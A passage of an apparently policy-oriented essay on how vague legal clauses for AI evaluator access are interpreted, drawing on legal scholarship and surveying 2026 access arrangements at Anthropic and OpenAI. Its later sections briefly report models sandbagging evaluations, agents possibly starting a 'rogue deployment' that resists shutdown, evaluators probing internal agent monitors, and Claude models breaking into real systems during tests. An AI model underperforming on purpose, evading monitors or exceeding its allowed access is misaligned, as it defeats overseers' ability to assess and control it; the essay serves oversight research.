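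Developers might also adapt to the list, as the neighbour does to the noise limit. If the list covers only the "incident log", staff have a reason to discuss embarrassing incidents elsewhere. Kaplow concedes that, with fraud, being specific in advance can similarly backfire when it helps people evade the law. This is a serious argument against making a list the auditor's only source of access, since part of an auditor's job is to find what a company would prefer not to show.

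How much these errors matter depends on the artifact. Korobkin's example of harmless over-inclusion is a ban on leaving any garbage in a park. The ban covers biodegradable scraps that would do no damage, but taking them home is little trouble for a picnicker. Similarly, if an auditor gets incident logs it turns out not to need, the developer has lost some staff time. Giving an auditor weights it doesn't need is riskier, because a thief who copied them would have the whole model. Lawmakers can therefore grant broad access to items that are often useful and easy to share, but they need to be more careful with items that are dangerous to share.

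High stakes make errors in both directions more harmful, so they don't clearly favour rules or standards. They do make it worth spending more on individual decisions. Kaplow observes that nobody commissions many expert studies for an ordinary negligence case. The parties might do so for a model that could help design a pathogen, but a careful ruling on access is not much use if it arrives after the model has caused the harm.

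Kaplow notes that the difference between rules and standards may largely disappear when an official decides before the conduct occurs, as with a licence. Unlike the Illinois procedure, the European one has the advantage of such an advance decision.

### Precedent and confidential disputes

Standards often become more definite as courts apply them. Korobkin imagines a law requiring landlords to provide "habitable" apartments. One court decides that an apartment without heating is not habitable, and a second court treats the question as settled. The standard then includes a rule about heating, though whether a leaky roof makes an apartment uninhabitable still depends on the circumstances.

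Johnston (1991), in *Uncertainty, Chaos, and the Torts Process*, describes the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's account of how standards become rules. In his account, judges first let juries decide accident cases under the general standard of negligence. Over many cases, judges learned which precautions made sense in which circumstances and turned this knowledge into rules by directing juries how to decide. Johnston doubts that the law moves steadily in this direction and argues that it swings back and forth between rules and open balancing tests. Even so, a precedent gives people some guidance while it lasts.

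If people expect precedents, the case for starting with a standard is much stronger. Suppose that five published decisions would settle enough questions to cut the cost of each later audit under the open clause from $150,000 to $60,000. The list would then break even after 45 audits instead of 15, and five developers would take nine years to reach 45.

Kaplow thinks lawyers overstate this benefit. A precedent offers no guidance until a court sets it, and many courts know little more when they decide than the lawmaker knew at the start. A court may learn only from the one case that happened to reach it, so commissioning a study at the outset is often a better way to gather information.

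Disputes over evaluator access may never produce precedents. When a developer refuses a request, the auditor may accept a substitute or give up, and a confidentiality agreement may prevent both from discussing it. The next auditor then has to argue about "reasonably necessary" from the beginning, so the cost per audit stays close to $150,000 and the break-even point stays close to 15. If so, a legislature that chose an open clause could not rely on practice to clarify it.

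The parties learn something from private experience, but the developer learns more because it takes part in every audit of its own models and remembers which objections worked. A newly hired auditor knows only its own cases and may not be free to discuss them.

Secrecy does less damage if an official sees the disputes. The FRONTIER Act would require the licensed verifier to report material limitations to the government, which could issue guidance without naming the companies. The European Commission can draw on its own earlier decisions, whether or not it publishes them. Illinois doesn't expressly require an auditor to report what the developer withheld, so its officials may have little to learn from.

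### What firms know and regulators don't

A lawmaker who commissions a study may still not find out what compliance would cost, because only the companies know. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014) model this problem in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*. In their model, a regulator is considering a precaution that benefits the public but not the firm that pays for it. The precaution costs some firms less than the public benefit and others more, so ideally only the low-cost firms would take it. Each firm knows its own cost, but the regulator knows only how likely each cost is and has to set the same requirement for every firm.

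With a rule, the regulator has to decide based on probabilities. If a precaution is worth V to the public and costs a firm either L or H, with V between the two, the regulator should require it when the probability that a firm is low-cost exceeds (H − V) / (H − L). For example, a secure facility where evaluators can work with a model's weights might be worth $10 million to the public and cost some developers $4 million and others $14 million. (These figures are also invented.) The regulator should require it if more than 40% of developers are likely to be low-cost.

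With a standard, the regulator announces only that firms must take due care, watches what they do, and then sets the requirement. A firm that has done too little must catch up, which usually costs more than acting at once. Low-cost firms therefore have a reason to build early, and high-cost firms to wait. If there are many small firms, the share that build early gives the regulator useful evidence about costs, and no single firm can change the outcome by holding back. When the regulator is very uncertain about costs, this evidence can be worth more than the money firms waste by guessing wrong.

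A single large firm can exploit a regulator that waits until after construction to decide what to require. Suppose a secure facility is worth $10 million, and one developer could include it in a new building for $4 million or add it afterwards for $12 million. The developer leaves it out, knowing that a regulator that weighs costs against benefits won't insist on adding it later. A rule announced before construction solves the problem, provided the developer believes that the regulator will enforce it. Kotowski and colleagues assume that it will, because a regulator may be worse off if it doesn't enforce a rule it has announced.

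Frontier AI is closer to the single-firm case, since a handful of companies know that what they do now will influence what regulators later regard as normal. A developer may have a reason to give less access than it easily could, because generous access would show regulators that a strict requirement was easy to meet. Kotowski and colleagues mention a similar effect among banks, which make a ban more likely when they avoid an activity because they expect it to be banned.

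Some gaps in evaluator access are much easier to fix later than others. A developer can raise an evaluator's query limit at short notice, so leaving the limit to a standard does little harm. But if a developer never recorded what its internal AI agents did, no later order can recreate the logs. If it deleted the version of a model from before safety training, it may have to repeat expensive work to get that version back. This is a good argument for a bright-line duty to create and keep certain records, even if the law leaves open who may see them.

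In this model, the Illinois clause gives the state few of the benefits of a standard, because the state learns little about what developers choose to do and no official later sets a clear requirement. The developers still have their reasons to hold back.

The model also assumes that the regulator knows how much the precaution is worth. The benefits of evaluator access are about as uncertain as its costs, and the access developers volunteer is a poor guide to how many dangers an evaluator would find with more.

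### Who fills in the standard

Kaplow's comparison assumes that a judge or other official fills in what a standard leaves open. That official may be slow and consider only a few of the relevant factors, but has no stake in the answer. In Illinois, however, the developer first decides what is "reasonably necessary", and unless the auditor objects, no one else ever decides.

This makes the cost comparison misleading. Suppose auditors learn that arguing is pointless and accept whatever the developer offers. With no disputes to pay for, an audit under the open clause might cost only $40,000. The list would then save just $10,000 per audit and take 180 audits, or 36 years, to break even. This calculation omits the value of the material that developers withhold, which belongs in b, the value of better compliance under the list. If that material would have been worth $110,000 per audit to the public,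 the list would again break even after 15 audits. A single serious safety problem that an auditor missed could easily cost more than $110,000.

The main advantage of a standard is that someone can fit it to the case, but this is worth much less if that person has an interest in the result. Korobkin points out that an adjudicator with a personal agenda can make a standard too broad or too narrow. The same adjudicator could misapply a rule, but the error would be more obvious and easier to correct on appeal. If a rule lists a log and the developer withholds it, anyone can see that the developer has broken the law. If a standard covers only logs that are "reasonably necessary" and the developer says this one isn't, an outsider would have to understand the audit to know whether that's wrong.

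A developer can in good faith misjudge what a vague standard requires. Korobkin describes experiments in which people read the same facts about a lawsuit and played either the plaintiff or the defendant, and each group thought the facts favoured its own side. If this self-serving bias leads developers to believe that limited access is enough, they will do less than the standard requires, contrary to the usual economic prediction that cautious people will do more to be safe. Disputes should also be more common, because errors about what the law requires will tend to widen the disagreement between the developer and the auditor.

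Hindsight could have the opposite effect. Korobkin argues that people who know an outcome overestimate how predictable it was. After an accident, a judge might well conclude that a withheld log had obviously been necessary, and a developer that foresaw this might give evaluators more access than it thought it had to. But the developer would have to expect a judge to consider the question, and in Illinois a judge may never do so.

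Industry custom can also give a standard its content. Korobkin notes that a standard based on what others in the same business do can be easier to follow than a complicated rule, because a company only has to look around. In an industry with hundreds of firms, custom is a fairly independent measure of any one firm's conduct. With five developers, each company's own practice makes up a fifth of the measure, and all five benefit if the standard stays low. In other fields, too, companies' own practice has shaped what vague legal terms mean. The auditing "best practices" that the Illinois Act refers to will develop among auditors whom the same few developers choose and pay, so they are less independent than they sound.

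The wording matters less if an official decides what it requires before the audit begins. The European Commission is not neutral, since it also conducts the evaluation, but its interest is in getting more access. Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary would approve a verifier's methods in advance, and the developer would have no part in the decision. A standard of this kind could suit frontier AI quite well, because the technology changes quickly and developers differ. If the developer decides what the same words require, most of that advantage is lost, and even a partly outdated list of required access may be better for the auditor because it guarantees some access.

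## What happens to vague legal terms once companies start applying them?

When an auditor first asks for a log under a clause that says "reasonably necessary", the company's lawyers and compliance staff usually decide what the words mean. If enough companies decide the same way, courts and regulators may come to treat that reading as the law. Sociologists call this process legal endogeneity, because the law gets its meaning from inside the organisations it is supposed to regulate. Most of the evidence comes from American employment law, where companies have been working out since 1964 what a broad ban on discrimination requires. But courts and regulators have sometimes asked for more than an industry was used to giving, and the 2026 access clauses differ in how easy they make that.

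### From grievance procedure to legal defence

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 and related US laws forbid employers to discriminate, but none requires a particular policy or office. In *Legal Endogeneity and the Limits of Equal Opportunity* (2004), the sociologist Lauren Edelman describes what followed as a six-stage cycle, starting with how companies hear about the law.

Managers seldom read statutes. They learn about them from lawyers, consultants and personnel staff, whom Edelman calls compliance professionals. These advisers often exaggerate the danger of lawsuits, partly because they also sell protection against them. They then recommend something visible, such as an equal opportunity office or an internal complaint procedure, and other companies copy it. Each company runs the new structure in its own way, and may record a complaint about racism as a personality clash.

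In the fourth stage, people inside and outside the company start to believe that an employer with a proper procedure has obeyed the law. This belief affects disputes in the fifth stage. An employee who never used the procedure may decide not to sue, or a lawyer may advise against suing. Finally, judges accept the procedure as evidence that the employer did not discriminate. The companies' version of compliance then becomes part of the law, and advisers can cite the judges' decisions to their next clients.

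The same thing could happen to an access clause. Suppose a law firm advises an AI developer to meet the "reasonably necessary" standard by letting auditors read summaries of its incident logs in a supervised room. A second developer hires the same firm and does the same. Auditors write the arrangement into their standard contracts because both clients insist on it, and new auditors learn the job that way. Five years later, an official has to decide whether a third developer broke the law by refusing to show the logs themselves. No developer has shown them before, so the easiest conclusion is that the law requires only summaries.

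None of this requires bad faith. The lawyers may sincerely think the room is a sensible compromise, and it does give auditors some access. Edelman also allows that the process can improve companies indirectly, by changing managers' ideas of how to run an organisation well.

Edelman, Uggen and Erlanger (1999), in *The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation*, compared employers' adoption of grievance procedures with the advice in personnel journals and the rulings of federal courts. The journals recommended the procedures as protection against discrimination suits before courts had given employers much reason to rely on them. Employers adopted them anyway, and courts later began to count them in employers' favour. The advice became sound partly because so many employers had followed it.

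Supreme Court decisions on sexual harassment show the change fairly clearly. In *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* (1986), a bank argued that it wasn't liable because the employee had never used its grievance procedure. The Court disagreed, noting that the procedure apparently required her to complain first to her supervisor, the man she accused. But it suggested that a better procedure would have strengthened the bank's case. In 1998 the Court turned this suggestion into a formal defence in *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*. In some harassment cases, an employer can now avoid liability by showing that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the help it offered.

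Under "reasonable care", a judge can still ask whether the procedure works, but not every judge has. Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, describe *Leopold v. Baccarat*, which a New York trial court decided in 2000. The employer's procedure had the same defect as the bank's: it told the employee to report harassment to the supervisor who was allegedly harassing her. It also gave no guarantee against retaliation. The employee testified that she and several co-workers had been too afraid to use it, and she cited guidance from the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that called for a way to bypass the harasser. The court replied that the guidance was not binding and that "any reasonable policy will do".

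### How often judges accepted the form

A few cases can't show whether *Leopold* was typical. In *When Organizations Rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) tested this on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999, taking every fiftieth qualifying opinion from a legal database that held about 51,000. Law students with at least 100 hours of training recorded how each judge treated 45 types of organisational structure, including anti-discrimination policies, employee handbooks and redundancy plans.

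The researchers counted a judge as deferring if the judge used a structure as evidence that the employer had not discriminated, either without checking whether it worked or despite strong signs that it didn't. In *Grubb v. W. A. Foote Memorial Hospital* (1984), an appeals court held it against a dismissed employee that he had not used the hospital's grievance procedure, even though the personnel director had told him it would be useless. The court also accepted that the hospital had carried out a general reduction in staff, even though he was the only person to lose his job.

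A judge who examined the structure did not count as deferring, whatever the result. In *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light* (1986), an employer said it had refused a woman a promotion because of its policy against employing relatives. The court ruled for her after finding that the company had often ignored the policy for men whose wives worked there, and that the promotion would not have broken it anyway.

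Deference became more common over the period. It appeared in 20% to 30% of trial court opinions during the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35% by 1999. The researchers found none in appeals court opinions before 1980, but it appeared in almost 30% of them by the mid-1990s. Krieger and colleagues treat these figures as a minimum because they counted even a brief look at a structure's adequacy as scrutiny rather than deference.

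The increase could have happened even if judges were as careful as before. The percentages are shares of all opinions, and as more employers adopted grievance procedures, judges had more chances to defer to them. A judge who deferred whenever an employer produced a procedure would have appeared in the figures more often in 1995 than in 1975. The rise is therefore good evidence that companies' structures became more important in court, as the theory predicts, but weaker evidence that judges changed how they think.

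*When Organizations Rule* also found that judges were most likely to defer when the employee had little power and when the legal question concerned something nobody could observe directly, such as the employer's motive. Judges deferred more in cases about motive than in harassment cases, even though the Supreme Court had made grievance procedures relevant only to harassment claims.

Krieger and colleagues also looked at who won in these opinions. Employees won at least something in 43% of the cases. After controlling for claim type, case stage and other factors, they found that each structure a judge accepted without scrutiny was associated with a drop of about two thirds in the employee's odds of winning anything. For an employee who started with a 43% chance, one such structure would lower it to about 20%, and one that the judge examined and found adequate would lower it to about 19%. An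 employer therefore gained almost as much from an unexamined structure as from one the judge had examined and approved. Judges also accepted structures without examining them almost twice as often as they examined and approved them.

Judges may have deferred because they had already decided for the employer and wanted a respectable reason. Krieger and colleagues concede that written opinions can't rule this out, but offer some evidence against it. The association was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees, and it persisted when they compared opinions by the same judge. It was also about as strong in a smaller set of 450 opinions where the law barred the judge from drawing inferences against the employee.

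These checks don't fully rule out that deference was more common in weak cases. If an employee has almost no evidence of discrimination, a busy judge has less reason to investigate the grievance procedure, and the employee would probably lose either way. So deference itself may account for only part of the fall from 43% to 20%. For an access clause, though, the judges' reasons for deferring matter less than the decisions they leave on record. Krieger and colleagues point out that employers who read a series of such decisions will conclude that an ineffective procedure protects them, whatever each judge's reason was.

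Krieger and colleagues cite research by Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) on which employer measures increased the number of women and minorities in management. Agreements with a federal agency that included goals and timetables for hiring or promotion worked. They committed the company to a result that the agency could count. Diversity training, diversity evaluations and networking programmes did little.

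### Caution can change the law too

In copyright law, practice changed the meaning of a vague term in the opposite direction, making the legal duty heavier. Gibson (2007), in *Risk Aversion and Rights Accretion in Intellectual Property Law*, starts from the American doctrine of fair use, which lets people copy parts of a work without permission in some circumstances. Its boundaries are vague, and the penalties for misjudging them can be severe.

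Take a documentary maker whose film includes eight seconds of a song playing on a shop radio. There is a 90% chance that this is fair use, but a lawsuit would cost $100,000 if it isn't, so the expected loss from going ahead is $10,000. A licence costs $2,000. The film-maker buys the licence, although the law probably doesn't require one. (The figures are invented.)

Many other film-makers do the same, and a market for short clips develops. This affects the law because courts deciding whether a use is fair consider its effect on the market for the original. Once people normally pay for eight seconds of a song, the owner can argue that anyone who doesn't pay is depriving it of income. Gibson calls this doctrinal feedback. Each buyer is only being prudent, but together they reduce what people can copy freely.

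The law on photocopying followed roughly this course. In *Williams & Wilkins v. United States* (1973), a federal court held that two government medical libraries could copy journal articles for researchers without paying the publisher. Publishers later set up a clearing house that sold licences for photocopies. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), the oil company Texaco lost its defence of similar copying by its scientists, partly because it could have bought a licence. The licensing market doesn't fully explain the different outcomes, since Texaco was a business and the libraries were public. But the Texaco court did rely on that market, and a dissenting judge objected that the reasoning was circular.

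A cautious developer could read a vague access clause broadly or narrowly, depending on which mistake would cost it more. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to give an auditor the transcripts of its internal AI agents. Its lawyers think there is a 30% chance that an official would later call a refusal unlawful. Sharing the transcripts carries a 1% chance of a leak that would cost $20 million, an expected loss of $200,000. If there is no fine for refusing, a cautious developer keeps the transcripts. If the fine is $1 million, refusing has an expected cost of $300,000, so it hands them over.

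Illinois does not list refusing access among the failures it can fine, so cautious developers there will tend to give auditors less access. If every developer withholds agent transcripts, an auditor who asks for them in 2031 will seem to be demanding something unusual. By contrast, section 5(e) of the FRONTIER Act would impose daily fines on a developer that refused a licensed verifier. Developers might then hand over items they weren't sure they had to share, and after a few years sharing them would seem normal, much as licensing short clips did.

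Many auditors may prefer never to ask for a model's weights, because an auditor that holds a copy becomes a target for thieves and could face an enormous claim if it lost them. That is prudent for each auditor, but it could establish that audits don't normally involve weights, even where an audit can't reach a sound conclusion without them.

### When a court or regulator asks for more

Common practice does not always settle what a vague standard means. The best-known American authority is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges from Virginia to New York each lost a barge in a gale off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio receiver. With a radio, each master would have heard the weather forecasts and could have sheltered in Delaware Bay. The tugs' owner pointed out that tug companies didn't generally supply radios.

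Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable anyway. He wrote that common practice is usually good evidence of reasonable care, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts have the final word. Under the same rule, an AI developer couldn't defend refusing access just by showing that every other developer also refuses.

The facts made the decision easier than that principle suggests. A suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, and one tug line already provided them, so the court could see that the precaution was practical. There was also no settled custom against radios, as Hand observed that some tugs had them and some didn't. An evaluator arguing for access to raw reasoning traces would be in a similar position if one developer already shared them without trouble, and in a much weaker one if none did. The first developer to offer generous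 access therefore supplies evidence against the rest, which gives developers another reason to hold back, besides the fear of stricter regulation that Kotowski and colleagues identified.

*The T.J. Hooper* also concerned "reasonable care", a phrase that doesn't mention custom, whereas the Illinois Act's reference to "best practices" directs a judge towards what auditors normally do. A developer could therefore reply to Hand's argument that the legislature chose custom as the measure. That reply isn't conclusive. In *United States v. Simon* (1969), a criminal case about misleading company accounts, expert accountants testified that the auditors had met the profession's standards, but the court refused to treat this as a complete defence. However, that case involved a jury, a prosecutor and a company that had collapsed. The EU regulation gives custom no such role, because it measures access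 against "the objectives of the evaluation".

A regulator can step in sooner than a court, before anyone has suffered a loss. Gilad (2014) argues in *Beyond Endogeneity* that research on legal endogeneity had practically ignored how regulators influence companies' ideas of compliance. The evidence is a detailed case study of how British financial firms responded to Treating Customers Fairly, an initiative of the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK's financial regulator.

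"Fairly" is a very vague legal term, and the FSA left firms to work out only part of its meaning. In 2006 it published six outcomes that customers should be able to expect, such as suitable advice and products that perform as firms have led them to expect. It then gave firms deadlines in 2008, first for collecting information about how they treated customers and later for showing that they treated them fairly. Gilad found that regulators and the firms' own professionals developed the term's meaning together. They presented the regulator's concerns in ways that sometimes matched and sometimes conflicted, which affected how the regulation worked in practice.

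Gilad's study shows that a regulator doesn't have to defer to the industry, but one initiative can't show how often regulators succeed. A regulator's involvement also doesn't guarantee a demanding result. During the same years, British banks were selling large amounts of payment protection insurance to people who did not need it or could not claim on it, and they later paid more than £30 billion in compensation. The FSA had influenced what firms wrote down and measured, but some of them still treated customers very unfairly.

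### What pushes the meaning down or up

*Let's Talk* (2019), an article on financial regulation, takes three causes of merely symbolic compliance from Edelman's book *Working Law*: ambiguous law, the lack of clear outcome measures, and intermediaries who interpret the law for companies. The court studies suggest a fourth cause, which is that challengers with enough resources rarely bring cases against companies. All four are present to varying degrees under the 2026 access clauses.

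Vague terms leave companies room to interpret them, and the Illinois clause leaves the most, because providing only documents would fit its word "materials". That practice would be harder to defend under the FRONTIER Act, which mentions staff and systems. In the EU, developers have less opportunity to settle the meaning among themselves because the Commission decides first.

Outcomes are harder to measure for access than for employment. An agency can count women in management, but the equivalent here would be the share of a model's serious problems that an evaluator discovered, and nobody knows the total. Researchers could get a partial answer by planting a known flaw in a model and seeing whether evaluators with a given level of access find it. Without such a test, officials will tend to count what is easy to count, such as hours in the reading room or pages supplied, and developers can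 increase both without showing an auditor anything awkward. A record of refused requests would be more informative. Section 5(e) comes close to requiring one, but the Illinois Act doesn't.

The effect of intermediaries depends on who pays them and who can dismiss them. Under the American clauses, developers choose their own examiners, though section 5(e) limits the choice to licensed organisations. The European Commission appoints its own experts.

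According to Edelman, paid advisers tend to exaggerate legal threats, which should make their clients do more, but they usually recommend structures that outsiders can see. So in Illinois one might expect impressive access procedures, with secure portals, request forms and a designated liaison officer, but an auditor might not be able to use them to get the minutes of a disputed release decision.

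Contested cases let someone outside the industry correct its interpretation, but companies have some control over which cases reach a decision. Edelman, drawing on earlier work by Marc Galanter, notes that organisations that are often in court can settle the cases they would probably lose and fight those they would probably win. An AI developer could likewise quietly let an auditor with a strong claim see a log, and go to court against one that had asked for far too much. Confidentiality already makes precedents on access unlikely, and the few that appear may favour developers because developers will have chosen which cases to fight.

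To make a vague term more demanding, a regulator has to see what several companies do, say what it expects before their practices become established, and have the power to enforce it. The federal employment commission had published sensible guidance on harassment procedures before *Leopold*, but the court could set it aside because it was not binding. The FSA, by contrast, supervised its firms and could fine them.

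The European Commission is in the best position by these tests, although it may evaluate too few models to develop a view. The FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary reject verifiers' plans that relied on limited access. But companies and would-be verifiers would presumably help write the first plans, and an official with no other example to follow might approve whatever they all proposed. Illinois gives its officials no explicit role in deciding what access an auditor needs.

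Basing a legal duty on companies' practice can also help the regulator if companies don't want to weaken that practice. The EU regulation lets the Commission ask for the access that a developer's own employees have. Developers could reduce that access only by taking tools away from their researchers, which would slow down their own work. They could still limit certain tools to a few people and argue that those people are exceptional, but that is harder to keep up than a shared habit of showing auditors only summaries.

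### Where employment law is a poor guide

Discrimination law covers very many employers, many of which never deal with a regulator, and compliance practices spread among them over many years through journals, conferences and consultants. The handful of companies that build frontier AI models could settle on a common practice in months, because only a few lawyers would have to talk to each other. But a single competent official could also learn what all of these companies do. Having so few companies speeds up the process but doesn't determine its direction.

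Employment law also has plaintiffs. Someone who loses a job knows it and can sue, even if the odds are poor. If a developer withholds a log that would have revealed a dangerous flaw, the people at risk don't know that the log exists. The auditor might object, but it has suffered no comparable injury and may want the contract again next year. In this respect, the employment research is too optimistic a guide to access. It describes a process in which judges eventually accept the companies' interpretation of the law, but a developer's interpretation of an access rule could become the effective law without any judge considering it.

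The comparison is too pessimistic in another respect. Judges deferred most when they had to decide something they couldn't observe, such as a manager's motive. Whether a developer handed over a particular file is easy to observe, so if the law names the file, an official can check compliance without relying on the company's procedures. This advantage shrinks under a "reasonably necessary" standard, because the official must then judge what the auditor needed, which is nearly as hard to observe from outside as a motive.

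Evaluators also have different incentives from personnel managers. A personnel manager works for the employer and gains from a procedure that keeps disputes quiet. Technical evaluators need access to do good work, and their reputations depend partly on finding problems. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it can compare what each provides, even if it can't always publish the comparison. A few such evaluators could establish demanding norms of good practice, as long as developers kept hiring them. Compliance auditors from large accounting or consulting firms may care more about keeping a client that buys other services than about seeing the model.

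AI audits may differ from employment law most in pace. The researchers found that appeals courts did not defer to employers' compliance practices until about 16 years after the Civil Rights Act, which gave Congress and the federal agencies time to notice how employers were complying. The first Illinois audits are due in 2028. What developers and their auditors agree on that year will probably be the template for the next round, since there will be no other completed audits under the Act to copy. An official who wants "reasonably necessary" to include more than documents would do better to publish that view in 2027 than to wait for a court to consider it.

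## What access do AI developers give evaluators today?

The first people to apply the words "reasonably necessary" will probably start from the access that companies already give voluntarily. In January 2026, that often meant a few days of querying a nearly finished model. By November, Anthropic had six METR staff working in its offices and OpenAI had agreed to let in four outside organisations. An official's description of normal practice would therefore vary widely with the month, the company and the evaluator.

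### Short tests and private contracts

Charnock and colleagues reviewed published reports from companies and evaluators, along with public information about earlier arrangements and proposed standards. They found that companies often gave evaluators only black-box access, sometimes with the model's chain of thought. Access varied between evaluations, evaluators often couldn't verify the little technical information they received, and they had days rather than weeks to work. Some more recent evaluations went better, and evaluators received reasoning traces and more time.

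A survey like this can only cover what someone has published. Brundage and colleagues write that when developers share non-public information, they typically do so under custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Charnock's account could therefore understate or overstate the access developers give. It would miss a developer that gave excellent access under a confidentiality agreement, as well as one that called off an evaluation halfway through.

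Evaluators who get a model early can still have limited access to it. OpenAI has let outsiders test early checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) since GPT-4. It told a Future of Life Institute survey (2025) that outside assessors had received early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the candidates for launch. METR, which also tested o3, reported in April 2025 that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging" (deliberate underperformance). An evaluator who sees only a model's failed attempts at hacking tasks can't easily tell whether it lacked the skill or held back, so its score is only a lower limit on what it can do. Reasoning traces help, although a model that hides an ability may not write down that it is doing so.

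METR has had much better access since then. For a review in October 2025, Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it their most capable internal models with raw chains of thought, plus non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR used this material in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* to assess whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one, but couldn't make it very hard to shut down.

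Evaluators have also attacked the companies' internal safeguards. A METR staff member spent three weeks trying to get past part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents, according to METR's list of its work. Later in 2026, one person from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. The evaluators found new vulnerabilities in both exercises. They could not have found them by querying a released model, because customers never interact with those monitors.

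### What evaluators learned from more access

Even a little extra access can change an evaluator's conclusions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, is based only on the internal version of a report that Anthropic published in August. The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was probably low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough. But examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

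They needed only the full text of an existing document to find this out, not model weights or special tools. Providing it must have taken Anthropic very little effort. But the Illinois guarantee of unredacted documents might not cover a separate risk report like this one.

Two weeks later, METR published a much deeper examination, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). For this review, Anthropic gave METR the private version of its Risk Report and extensive other data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low. It also thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

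Readers could not check much of the reasoning behind this. In the assessment that accompanied the review, METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic explained that the details could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The October reviewers, by contrast, saw a single document and had nothing redacted from their review, although Anthropic had the right to veto all of it. Giving evaluators more access may well lead to more redaction in what they publish, since the most useful evidence is often the most sensitive.

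A company may also discover problems while preparing records for an outsider. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the scan missed some transcripts, and staff noticed the gap in August while assembling transcripts for METR. The missed transcripts contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The episode suggests that a duty to hand over complete records can be useful even before an auditor reads them, though Anthropic might have noticed the gap anyway.

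### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". On 15 October the company announced that it had started to give METR this access. Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

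The six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report that quotes the announcement. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

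METR wrote that Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information" from the November assessment, which covers far more than the few narrow categories in the new terms. The assessment may have begun under an older agreement. It's hard to know how much difference the narrower categories will make until METR publishes something under the new terms.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November but argues that they fall short of that promise. OpenAI gives its assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as checkpoints, source code and training data, "based on what each evaluation needs". That last phrase is an open standard much like the one in Illinois, but set by the company itself.

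The four organisations have different scopes. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their own safeguards or those of their successors. METR will first examine OpenAI's largest training run to date that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, and METR can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. For six weeks from early December, its staff can review selected alignment tests and many transcripts from earlier training and testing. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work.

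| Arrangement | What the evaluator may see | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams use, plus conversations with staff | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in narrow preset categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | In the first stage, selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems and researchers | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
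| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information; no published results on internal-only models |

The main difference in scope is who has to justify a request. A METR employee at Anthropic who wants to investigate an odd result can apparently open the relevant tool or ask a colleague. Transluce can ask for access beyond the agreed list, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to employee-like access. It will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how that affected its conclusions. This should produce one of the first public records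 of refused requests.

The agreements also treat conversations differently. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for two weeks. If OpenAI declines to attest to this and the logs are missing, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and that this weakens Apollo's conclusions. The rule is sensible because an engineer can misremember, but it makes access to written records more important.

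Both companies can redact their assessors' reports, but OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. A few weeks' delay could matter a great deal if OpenAI released the model in the meantime. Transluce can't publish any results for internal-only models, so the public won't learn what it finds in the models outsiders know least about. The unredacted report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

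### Other developers and government institutes

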